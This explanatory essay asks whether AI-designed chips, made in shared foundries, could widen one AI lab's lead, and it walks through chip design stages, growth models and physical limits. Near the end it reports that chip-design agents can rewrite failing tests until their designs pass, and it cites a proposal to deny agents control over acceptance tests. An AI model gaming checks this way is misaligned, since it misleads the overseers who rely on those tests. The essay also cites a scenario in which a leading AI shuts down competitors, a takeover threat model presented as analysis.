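# AI-designed chips and shared chip factories: can hardware extend one AI lab's lead?

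## The question, and how an AI chip gets made

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on specialised processors. Most of these are merchant chips, which any buyer can order, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). A growing number are in-house chips, which an AI or cloud company designs for its own use. A company's AI capabilities depend on the quality of its software and on how much computing its chips supply. AI models have begun to help design these chips, which creates a chip design loop in which better models help engineers design better chips, and those chips run more or better models that help design the next chips.

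A lab has a six-month software lead if, on equal chips, its models do today what its rivals' models will do in six months. Such a lab might extend its lead by using its best models to help design an in-house chip, since no rival has such good help with its designs. But it must send the finished design to a factory that also works for its rivals and wait for the chips, and its rivals may catch up on software in the meantime.

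A lead can also grow considerably without becoming an escape. An escape happens when one lab gets so far ahead of all its rivals that they can no longer keep it in check. (The word doesn't refer here to a model getting out of its confinement.) *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an extreme case in which the nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but the lead grows until the leading AI can shut down or restrict any competitor it wishes. A lab whose models are twice as useful as anyone else's is far from that point, because its rivals can still sell competing products, hire away its staff and buy more chips.

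### Measuring a lead

The usual yardstick is effective compute. Researchers often define it, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, as the amount of training computing multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better software cuts the computing that a given level of capability requires. The same idea works for running models as well as training them. If one splits the computing into the number of chips and the quality of each, the result is:

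effective compute = software efficiency × number of chips × performance per chip

Different people control these factors. The lab can improve its software efficiency without anyone else's agreement. The number of chips it can get depends on its money, how many chips the factories can make, and how many other buyers have already reserved. Performance per chip depends on both the chip's designers, who decide how to arrange the circuits, and the manufacturer, whose process determines how small those circuits can be and how little power they draw.

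*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that software efficiency was improving about threefold a year. At that pace, a six-month software lead multiplies a lab's effective compute by √3, or roughly 1.7. A rival could cancel the lead with 1.7 times as many chips, or with chips 1.7 times as good. If software improved tenfold a year instead, the factor would be 3.2, so a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage in effective compute when software improves faster.

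The formula treats all of a lab's chips as alike. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained that a better chip design helps only the chips made after it, whereas a lab can apply better software at once to every GPU it already has. When a lab uses several generations of chips, the hardware side of the formula becomes a sum, in which the number of chips in each generation is multiplied by their performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab runs a million chips, that its models design one twice as good, and that the first 100,000 arrive. The lab's computing power rises by 20 per cent, but 100,000 more of the old chips would have raised it by 10 per cent anyway. If the models had instead doubled the efficiency of the lab's software, the original million chips would have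 done twice as much work.

The factors affect one another. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Shulman also told Patel that some gains that look like software improvements appear only when a lab can do a very large training run. Performance per chip depends on what the chip runs. Few programs get near a processor's theoretical top speed, and a lab that designs a chip around its own models may get better performance from it than a rival would from the same chip.

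### One chip and its makers

OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño, is a useful example. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it on June 24, 2026, with first deployment planned for the end of the year. The chip is designed for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. OpenAI said that its own models had sped up parts of the design work. It also described a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, which lead to better products, which bring in revenue for the next generation of infrastructure. Much of that flywheel depends on money rather than chip design, because a lab with better models can earn more and order more chips, whoever designs them. According to figures in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the frontier companies have been multiplying their computing power by three or four each year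 and their revenue by four or five.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between the idea of a chip and its mass production, many of them overlapping. In the first, planning and architecture, engineers decide what the chip is for, how much power and silicon it may use, how wide to make the units that multiply matrices (the main arithmetic of neural networks), how much memory to put on the chip and how data will move. An AI lab's private knowledge matters most at this stage. OpenAI knew which models it meant to serve and where existing chips delayed them by supplying data too slowly, and it designed an architecture that moves data less. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI did the core design, while the American chip company Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity, among other things.

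Engineers then describe the circuit in RTL (register transfer level) code, which specifies what every part of the circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. The code is nearly always written in a language called SystemVerilog. In most modern chips that combine many functions, Wong and colleagues put the custom share of the RTL at only 20 to 30 per cent. The rest consists of ready-made blocks under licence, such as processor cores from Arm, memory controllers and other interfaces from Synopsys, and fast input and output circuits from Broadcom if Broadcom is handling the rest of the design.

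Verification comes next and can take up to 70 per cent of the project's effort. Engineers simulate the circuit, feed it millions of random but legal inputs, and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. For some properties, they can prove mathematically that no sequence of inputs will break a rule; if the rule can fail, the proof software returns a counterexample. Engineers check so carefully because a serious fault in the finished chip means buying a new set of masks, the stencils through which the factory projects the circuit onto silicon. A set costs tens of millions of dollars for one advanced chip.

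The code still has to become a physical layout. Software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates on the die and route the wires between them. Timing is the hard part. At 5 gigahertz, a clock tick lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, so a design whose slowest path also takes 0.2 nanoseconds has no margin for manufacturing variation. Broadcom did this work, called silicon implementation, for Jalapeño. When the layout passes its final checks, the designers export it as a file of several gigabytes and, in a step called tape-out, send it to the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs.

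Until tape-out, the chip exists only as information, and an AI model can in principle work on all of it. After that, the work is physical. The foundry, which for Jalapeño is the Taiwanese company TSMC, makes the masks and takes silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Its most important tools include lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print the circuit pattern. The processor also needs memory beside it. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* mentions an unusually large compute element paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM for AI chips on a large scale. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC's main version of it is called CoWoS.

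Engineers test the first chips that come back and usually find faults. The first version, called A0, rarely goes into mass production, and one or more revised versions, called steppings, follow. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, handles the last step for Jalapeño by building the boards and racks that go into data centres.

| Step | Who does it | What rival labs share |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The lab, or a merchant designer such as Nvidia | Little, unless they buy the same merchant chip |
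| Circuit description (RTL) | The chip's designers | Licensed blocks from Arm, Synopsys, Broadcom and others |
| Verification | The designers and their partners | Simulators from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Physical layout | The designers or a partner such as Broadcom | Layout software, and often the partner |
| Wafer processing | TSMC | TSMC's factories, with ASML's machines in them |
| Memory and packaging | Three memory makers; TSMC | HBM supply and packaging lines |
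| Boards and racks | Manufacturers such as Celestica | Often the same manufacturers |

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens appear repeatedly because they sell the electronic design automation (EDA) software that engineers use to design every advanced chip. The sharing in the table has two different effects. Suppliers of tools and design services can carry an improvement from one customer to the next. Broadcom, for instance, extensively reuses its own logic across different custom designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. But customers have to divide a factory's output, so a wafer that TSMC processes for OpenAI is unavailable to Nvidia or Google, no matter how good the chip design is.

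### Better designs, better processes, more factories

Hardware can improve when someone designs a better chip for an existing process node (a generation of manufacturing technology), improves the manufacturing process, or builds more factories. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the Jalapeño chip on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, part of the family TSMC calls N3.

A better design on an existing node gets more useful work out of the same kind of transistor. A software lead could speed up this kind of progress most directly, since the lab can do much of the work itself and the factory need not change. Shulman's example was Nvidia, which owns no factories and sends its designs to TSMC as files. If AI could do the work of Nvidia's ten thousand or more designers, and do as much of it as a million people, it would quickly achieve the gains that TSMC's existing nodes allow. Davidson and colleagues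 estimate that a foundry can start making a new design within weeks, though producing a large stock of the new chips takes much longer. But the node limits what any design on it can achieve, and faster design work would use up the easy gains sooner.

A better process raises that limit. It gives designers transistors that are smaller or use less power, or yields more good chips from the same factory, so it can raise both performance per chip and the number of chips. The people who know how to do this work at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers, and an AI lab has much less to offer them. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside those companies, as Davidson and colleagues point out, so a lab has little written material on which to train a model, and the experiments need real equipment. When ASML improves its most advanced machines, someone must still build them and install them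 in a factory before they can improve any chips. TSMC would also have a strong reason to sell the better process to all its large customers.

New factories increase only the number of chips. A factory needs land, machines, power and construction crews, and takes years to build. A lab can help pay for one, and robots may one day build them, but a six-month lead in software is over long before a new factory produces its first wafer.

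Davidson and colleagues put design and process research in a single "chip technology" feedback loop and factories in a separate "chip production" loop. That grouping is sensible for asking how fast AI as a whole might progress, and they acknowledge in an appendix that chip design turns around much faster than ASML's research. But in a race between labs, the distinction between design and process matters a great deal, because a lab can own a chip design and keep it secret, while TSMC owns the process it uses to make chips.

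### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested something close to the chip design loop in the early 1960s. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often dated 1966), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion", but he did not discuss who would manufacture them.

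Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to chip companies. Someone had objected that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. In response, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) asks how much slower Intel's engineers would work if their computers were ten years out of date. Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling would take perhaps nineteen months instead of eighteen. A reader protested that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of them. The reader's objection is somewhat stronger now, because the simulations used to verify a chip before tape-out often need more computing power than a company's own servers can provide.

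Now suppose that the engineers run on the chips, as software, and think faster whenever the chips get faster. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then work at double speed, so the next takes nine, the one after that four and a half, and the whole infinite series fits into thirty-six months. Yudkowsky also gave a continuous version. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the research time that the engineers experience. If computer speed grows exponentially with research, it equals e^*y* in suitable units, and since research time passes at the speed of the computers,

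d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity.

Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and did not believe in the infinity, since physics limits computation. He used it to show how much stronger the feedback is when researchers run on their own product than when they only use it. The scenario also assumes that robots provide hands and sensors that speed up along with the minds. If they do not, Yudkowsky wrote, the equation should use the progress of sensors and manipulators instead. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out components that even the simplest growth models usually include.

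In 2013 Yudkowsky took factories into account. He still held that chip progress ought to speed up if the researchers ran on computers, but he no longer expected Moore's Law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would sooner improve its algorithms and spread onto existing hardware than wait for a new generation of chips from "Intel-style factories", because the returns on that investment would come too slowly. Shulman also ranked chip design below software.

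Davidson and colleagues take the hardware loops more seriously but still find them slower than the software loop, because chips have to be manufactured. They argue that if software alone could drive very rapid progress, one company might pull far ahead. If progress also needs better chips, the owners of the semiconductor supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain some power over it. Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario in which the delays shrink, because a large burst of software progress produces AI that finds ways to manufacture chips much more quickly.

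## How strong the loop from AI to better chips could be

Davidson and colleagues describe three loops: software, chip technology and chip production. In the software loop, AI replaces the technical staff of AI companies and develops better AI. The chip technology loop covers design and process research. In the chip production loop, robots would build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

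They expect AI to take over software research first. AI companies do that work entirely on computers, can generate training data from their own operations, and need only about three months to train a new model, so they see results quickly. Chip research comes second because its tasks are more varied and often depend on unwritten knowledge and physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robots, and robotics has improved slowly. The earlier loops can continue after the later ones start, since new chips allow further software improvements suited to them.

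Davidson and colleagues give these estimates, which they call very rough:

| Loop | Delay in each round | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold, of which a hundredfold with current technology |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

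The percentages apply once AI has taken over the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The estimated chance that progress accelerates is about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together. Here, progress accelerates if each step in capability takes less time than the one before. Even a slow loop can accelerate, so chip technology can have a better chance of accelerating than software despite its longer delays.

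### When a feedback loop accelerates

Better chips let AI do more research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares these effects using *r*, a number from growth economics that measures how many times performance doubles when total research to date doubles.

Let *C* be cumulative research on chips and *H* the performance of the best design, with both equal to 1 today. Then *H* = *C*^*r*. Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on these chips, so that chips twice as good allow twice as much research per year:

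d*C*/d*t* = *aH* = *aC*^*r*

Here *a* is the amount of research AI does per year at the start, as a fraction of all previous research. This example uses *a* = 0.25.

Each doubling of performance takes less time than the last only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* = 1, the solution is *C* = e^(*at*), and performance doubles every 2.8 years indefinitely. The AI does more research every year, but each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and the two effects cancel. If *r* = 2, the solution is *C* = 1/(1 − *at*), which becomes infinite after four years. Cumulative research doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and performance quadruples each time. If *r* is one half, performance rises by the same absolute amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

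Davidson and colleagues illustrate acceleration with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it.

The equation assumes that a chip starts doing research as soon as its design is finished. In reality the factory has to make it first. If a fixed delay *D* separates design from use, the AI researchers run on chips designed *D* years ago:

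d*C*/d*t* = *a* × [*C*(*t* − *D*)]^*r*

With this delay, performance can't become infinite at any date. For the first *D* years, all research runs on designs that existed at the start, so it produces finite improvements. Those improvements determine the pace of research for the next *D* years, so the improvements in that period are finite too, and the same is true of every later period.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose cumulative research is *X* at some moment. After a delay of *D* years, every chip in use is at least as good as the designs of that moment, so the AI adds at least *aDX*^*r* to cumulative research over the next *D* years. Cumulative research therefore grows by a factor of at least *aDX*^(*r* − 1) over the full 2*D* years. When *r* is above 1, this factor rises with *X*, whereas under exponential growth the factor would stay constant.

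Solving the equations with *a* = 0.25 gives the following performance for the best finished design, if AI does all its research on chips of performance 1 until the first new ones arrive:

| Year | *r* = 1, no delay | *r* = 2, no delay | *r* = 2, one-year delay | *r* = 2, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Infinite | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | – | 56 | 16 |
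| 8 | 7.4 | – | 2,200 | 76 |

With a one-year delay, performance grows by a factor of 1.6 in the first year and almost 9 in the eighth. Lengthening the delay to two years makes performance after eight years nearly thirty times lower.

A delay slows progress only a little while research is slow, but much more once research is fast. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.25, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 2.8 to 3.4 years. If AI researchers became eight times as productive, performance would double every four months without the delay, but only about every ten months with it. In a talk for the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. AIs equal to a million engineers could do that much work in about a day if they could divide it perfectly. They can't,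 but even if they only roughly approached that speed, manufacturing would take up most of the cycle.

The equation also overstates the loop's strength because it assumes that all the chips used for research are new. A lab with many old chips would gain more slowly.

### Where the estimate of five doublings comes from

Davidson and colleagues start from *r* = 5 for chips, a figure from Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*. From 2006 to 2022, GPU computing power per dollar grew by 28 per cent a year, while the semiconductor industry's cumulative research spending grew by 5.4 per cent a year after inflation. The report divides the first rate by the second to get 5.2. The same calculation for computing hardware in general gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so returns have fallen, though they remain far above 1.

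The estimate of *r* depends heavily on whose research is counted. The denominator includes research on all kinds of semiconductors, and a good part of it has little to do with AI chips. According to the takeoff report, Nvidia's own research spending grew by 14 per cent a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28 per cent by that instead gives an *r* of only about 2. This is probably too low, since Nvidia's GPUs also benefited from research at TSMC, whose spending grew by just 4 or 5 per cent a year, and since Nvidia's research budget pays for much besides chip design. But an AI lab that designs chips and manufactures none resembles Nvidia more than it resembles the whole industry. Davidson's report acknowledges that spending on AI chip design has probably grown faster than the industry total.

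More recent data show faster progress. Epoch AI calculates that AI chip performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years. However, nearly all of the rise came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A period with only one such switch is too short to give a reliable new value for *r*.

It is also unclear whether returns measured during slow growth would apply to a sudden influx of AI researchers. The industry added about 5 per cent a year to its accumulated research. AI might multiply the yearly amount many times, and a large workforce that starts all at once will duplicate some work and have to wait for results that extra researchers cannot speed up, a problem economists call "stepping on toes". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work both measuring returns to research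 away from steady growth and extending its model to hardware.

Davidson's report describes a different lag: faster growth in yearly research spending takes more than ten years to fully affect the pace of progress, because *r* relates performance to cumulative research. This lag applies when spending rises gradually. If the research workforce grew tenfold overnight, cumulative research would immediately start growing much faster.

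### When AI does only the thinking

The figure of 5 covers all the inputs to hardware research, including people, laboratory equipment and test wafers. AI would multiply only the thinking, which Davidson and colleagues assume makes up 60 per cent of the inputs when humans do it, so they reduce *r* from 5 to 3.

This reduction assumes that extra thinking stays useful however scarce experiments become. In the simplest model that gives such a result, a 1 per cent increase in thinking always has the same effect as a 0.6 per cent increase in all research inputs. A hundred times as much thinking in the same laboratories would then be equivalent to about sixteen times as much research (100^0.6). But if engineers must alternate between thinking and experiments, and experiments take 40 per cent of the time on every project, even infinitely fast thinking would let them finish projects only 2.5 times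 as fast.

A single *r* for all chip technology doesn't capture the difference between chip architecture and manufacturing. The first model fits architecture better, because architects can try out most ideas in simulation, and better chips provide more computing power for simulations. The second model fits manufacturing better, because engineers can use simulations to choose what to try but have to process real wafers on a real machine to find out whether it works.

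Davidson and colleagues then double their estimate from 3 to 6, because better chips let a lab both run more AI researchers and train smarter ones. They count this as two doublings of research for each doubling of hardware. They lower the figure to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and reduce it further, without giving a number, in deference to experts who think the current technology is near its limits. They conclude that *r* is still "comfortably above 1". The 65 per cent is a judgement that allows for error in these steps, rather than the result of a formula.

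This arithmetic combines two questions, how much research improves chips and how much the improved chips increase research. If the amount of research per year grows as *H*^*b*, where the calculation so far assumed *b* = 1, the equation becomes d*C*/d*t* = *aC*^(*rb*), and progress accelerates when *r* × *b* is greater than 1. Davidson and colleagues' doubling from 3 to 6 amounts to setting *b* at 2. With *r* = 3, progress would still accelerate if *b* were only 0.4. But applying the same 60 per cent to the lower figure of 2, which is based on Nvidia's spending, gives an *r* of 1.2, and *b* then has to be more than 0.83. Experiments, or tasks that AI can't do, might well hold *b* below that.

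Some critics doubt the link from better machines to better research. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may resemble chess, where extra computing power brings steeply diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, it grows over time like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. In the equation above, this corresponds to a *b* close to zero. The post calls this plausible but says that nobody can know for sure. The history of chips can't settle the matter, because the estimates of *r* come from a period when people did most of the research. That history shows that research improved chips a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence of how far better chips would improve AI researchers.

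*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI-driven research would differ from the old loop, in which better chips run better design tools. Faster design software speeds up only part of the work, but AI would do a growing share of the tasks, so improvements in AI would speed up more and more of it.

Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, models how much AI can accelerate research in any field. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at those tasks, and how severely the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Trammell and Korinek review models of the whole economy. In these models, machines that can produce everything, including more machines, reliably bring much faster growth, but automating research alone may not.

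*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek also co-wrote, is more optimistic about bottlenecks. In its model, progress in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. When they fully automate software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, a simulation produces infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances fast enough. That condition is much easier to meet for circuit design than for work in a chip factory. If every loop in the model had a fixed delay, the infinity would disappear, as it does in the simple equation, although growth might still be very fast.

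### How much better chips can get

Whatever *r* is today, it must fall towards zero as chips approach the limits of physics. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop runs into some limiting factor, and that for chips this factor is the manufacturing process. Davidson and colleagues agree that acceleration is always just one part of an S-shaped curve, but they dispute how soon the curve flattens.

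Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more computing a chip could do per joule of energy. CMOS is the transistor technology on which today's processors depend. They added the two main energy costs of an operation, which come from switching transistors and from charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

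They estimated the energy per switch starting from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor that holds its bit reliably probably needs ten to a hundred times that much energy. They assumed that even a very good design must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for an operation on 4-bit numbers.

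Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the energy needed to charge a given length of wire has hardly fallen in one or two decades. Ho and colleagues allowed for a tenfold improvement there, which they considered optimistic, and for voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

They then drew many random combinations from these ranges, which gave a central result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU manages about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large: the range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The estimate also excludes analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and other departures from current technology.

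According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, chips would take about sixteen years to improve 207-fold and reach the limit. If AI sped up this progress tenfold, they would get there in under two years, and the loop would then end unless it led to a new technology.

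Chip prices matter to a lab as well as energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues noted that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Cheaper chips could therefore increase a lab's computing power considerably without any gain in efficiency, if the lab could get enough electricity.

The millionfold figure comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The calculation starts with Landauer's limit, which permits about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation needs about ten erasures, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the roughly 10¹³ that today's chips can do. But this leaves out the safety margin that Ho and colleagues think a reliable transistor needs. A tenfold to hundredfold margin would reduce the potential gain to between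 30,000-fold and 300,000-fold, and the wires would reduce it further.

Reversible computing might go beyond Landauer's limit because it avoids erasing information. The essay *Brain Efficiency* objects that reversible signals in electronic wires would require superconductors, and argues that these are impractical for the foreseeable future. In any case, engineers would need new devices, and factories that can make them, to get beyond the first few hundredfold gain, because rearranging the circuits on an existing process wouldn't be enough.

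### What designers achieved and what factories achieved

Nvidia has published a breakdown of its own progress that helps separate design from manufacturing. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a keynote by Dally, attributes a thousandfold gain in single-chip performance over ten years to several factors that multiply. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the list to the Blackwell generation, for a total gain of about 5,000 times over twelve years.

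| Source of the gain | Ten years, from the 2023 keynote | Twelve years, from the 2024 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the die area | – | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The largest gain came from using fewer bits per number. To multiply two numbers, a chip must combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 4. The next largest gain came from doing more arithmetic per instruction. In his Singapore talk, Dally explained that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data took about 30 picojoules, while the arithmetic took 1.5. To spread this overhead over more arithmetic, Nvidia introduced instructions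 that multiply small matrices. One of these does 128 operations, which take 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. On current GPUs the overhead is about 11 per cent of the arithmetic energy.

Manufacturing contributed much less than the names of the processes suggest. According to Dally, the spacing of the metal wires, which matters most, shrank by a factor of a little less than three between the 28 and 4 nanometre processes, while the names imply a factor of seven. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, manufacturing accounts for only about 13 per cent of the twelve-year gain.

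This breakdown probably overstates design's contribution. A 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one, and weighting each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch AI does, reduces the 5,000 to about 630. Doubling the die area uses twice as much silicon, so a foundry's wafers yield no more computing. Dally also measures the contribution of the manufacturing process by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also make room for more arithmetic units. Even with these corrections, design contributed far more than manufacturing.

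That seems encouraging for a lab with excellent AI designers and no factory, but Nvidia can't repeat its two largest gains. A 4-bit format can't shrink by another factor of eight, and removing the remaining 11 per cent of instruction overhead would help very little. Dally's 2024 slides forecast about another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement. Epoch AI has estimated that software efficiency improves threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold hardware gain is worth roughly two years of software progress. That would be a substantial advantage for the first lab to achieve it, but far smaller than a millionfold gain.

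An AI lab's knowledge of its own models could help it find further gains. The short formats worked because researchers found ways to train and run neural networks with less precise numbers. According to Dally, Nvidia's newest 4-bit format is about as accurate as 6-bit formats because Nvidia chose better ways to scale the numbers and better cutoffs for extreme values. A lab that can test such choices on its own unreleased models might find better ones for its chip.

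The lab can also build a more specialized chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need. Any chip needs some of the extra transistors for control, speed and reliability, but others are there because a GPU has to run many kinds of program. A chip for one family of models can leave out some of those. The risk is that the lab's own researchers invent a different kind of model before the chips arrive. Dally argues for programmable GPUs because algorithms keep changing. He works for the company that sells them, but his argument gets stronger as AI research speeds up, since the software then changes more in each year between a chip's design and its use.

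Some of the benefit of an in-house chip comes from paying less for it, not from better engineering. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. A lab that designs its own chip can avoid much of Nvidia's margin and buy more computing with the same money. But it gains this advantage only once, whereas the chip design loop needs each generation to be better than the last.

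## What AI has done for chip design so far

AI systems now do some of the work at every stage of chip design, from idea to tape-out. The time this saves depends largely on checking, because faults that remain at tape-out are costly.

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes AI tools that improve a single step from agents, which plan a task, write code, run the design software and use its error messages to correct their work. An agent's language model proposes a design, and ordinary software (compilers, simulators and timing analysers) determines whether it passes. The survey argues that these checks let an unreliable model do reliable engineering, but they don't catch every mistake.

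### The design stages and their checks

In the architecture stage, engineers have to predict what the chip will need to run when it arrives, and no test can confirm their prediction. But they can use a simulator of the planned chip to estimate how fast a design would run today's workloads, and an AI agent can try many more variants in the simulator than a person can. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI's simulator for the Jalapeño chip came within 5 per cent of the real hardware.

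Agents write RTL code quickly, and engineers can simulate it and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such a comparison proves by having four coding agents design circuits that run small language models. Across 9,136 attempts, the agents had most trouble with the values that a circuit stores from one token to the next. For example, a circuit may save a result before the next module is ready to accept it, then save it again while waiting. The current token is still correct, and the output goes wrong only when a later step reads the duplicate. In a small circuit that the researchers built with this fault, the stored values were wrong from the second step, but the first wrong token came at the sixth, so a test of five tokens would have missed the fault.

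Agents' success rate rose by 25 to 47 percentage points when the tests showed them the first wrong stored value as well as the wrong outputs. But of 69 designs that had passed every test, including hidden ones, 45 failed when the researchers tried new inputs and conditions. More than a third of the agents' attempts to speed up a working circuit ended without a correct circuit.

Human teams also let faults through. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Zihao Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon.

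Verification takes more effort than any other stage, so a lab has the most to gain from automating it. Agents now write test plans, test programs and assertions (rules that the circuit must never break), and they trace failures back to lines of code. Researchers measure how good the tests are by planting faults in a design and counting how many the tests catch. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used this method to evaluate assertions that their agent wrote for 83 real designs. The assertions caught 18 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 10 per cent for the same language model without the agent software. A third of the assertions did not hold even before faults were planted.

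An agent can also rewrite a failing test until its design passes. Zihao Wang points out that this changes the requirement without anyone's approval, and proposes that agents have no control over the tests that decide whether a design is accepted. Even tests that no agent has altered have gaps. A simulation covers only the cases it ran, a proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and a timing analysis doesn't check whether the answers are right.

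With strict enough tests, though, agents can do demanding work. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents add performance features to BOOM, an open-source processor core. The modified core correctly executed a standard test suite of at least 25 trillion instructions, ran faster than the original, and stayed within its limits on area and clock speed. The agents started from a working processor and had a test suite that other researchers had written.

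Layout has the most complete automatic checks. Software checks whether every signal arrives in time, whether the shapes obey the foundry's rules, and whether the layout matches the circuit. Agents choose settings for the layout tools, move blocks and repair violations, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents do these tasks. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) found that none of the related benchmarks it reviewed tested the repair of the last rule violations before tape-out. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on 353 physical design tasks.

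Companies that sell design software report large speedups at single stages. Synopsys reported a speedup of up to 50 times for one workflow that produces tested RTL. If that work took a fifth of a project, a 50-fold speedup would shorten the whole project by just under 20 per cent. Faster agents also have to wait for slow tools. For one mid-sized circuit in *AIChipBench*, a full round of tests and synthesis took 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours could complete only four rounds.

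### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

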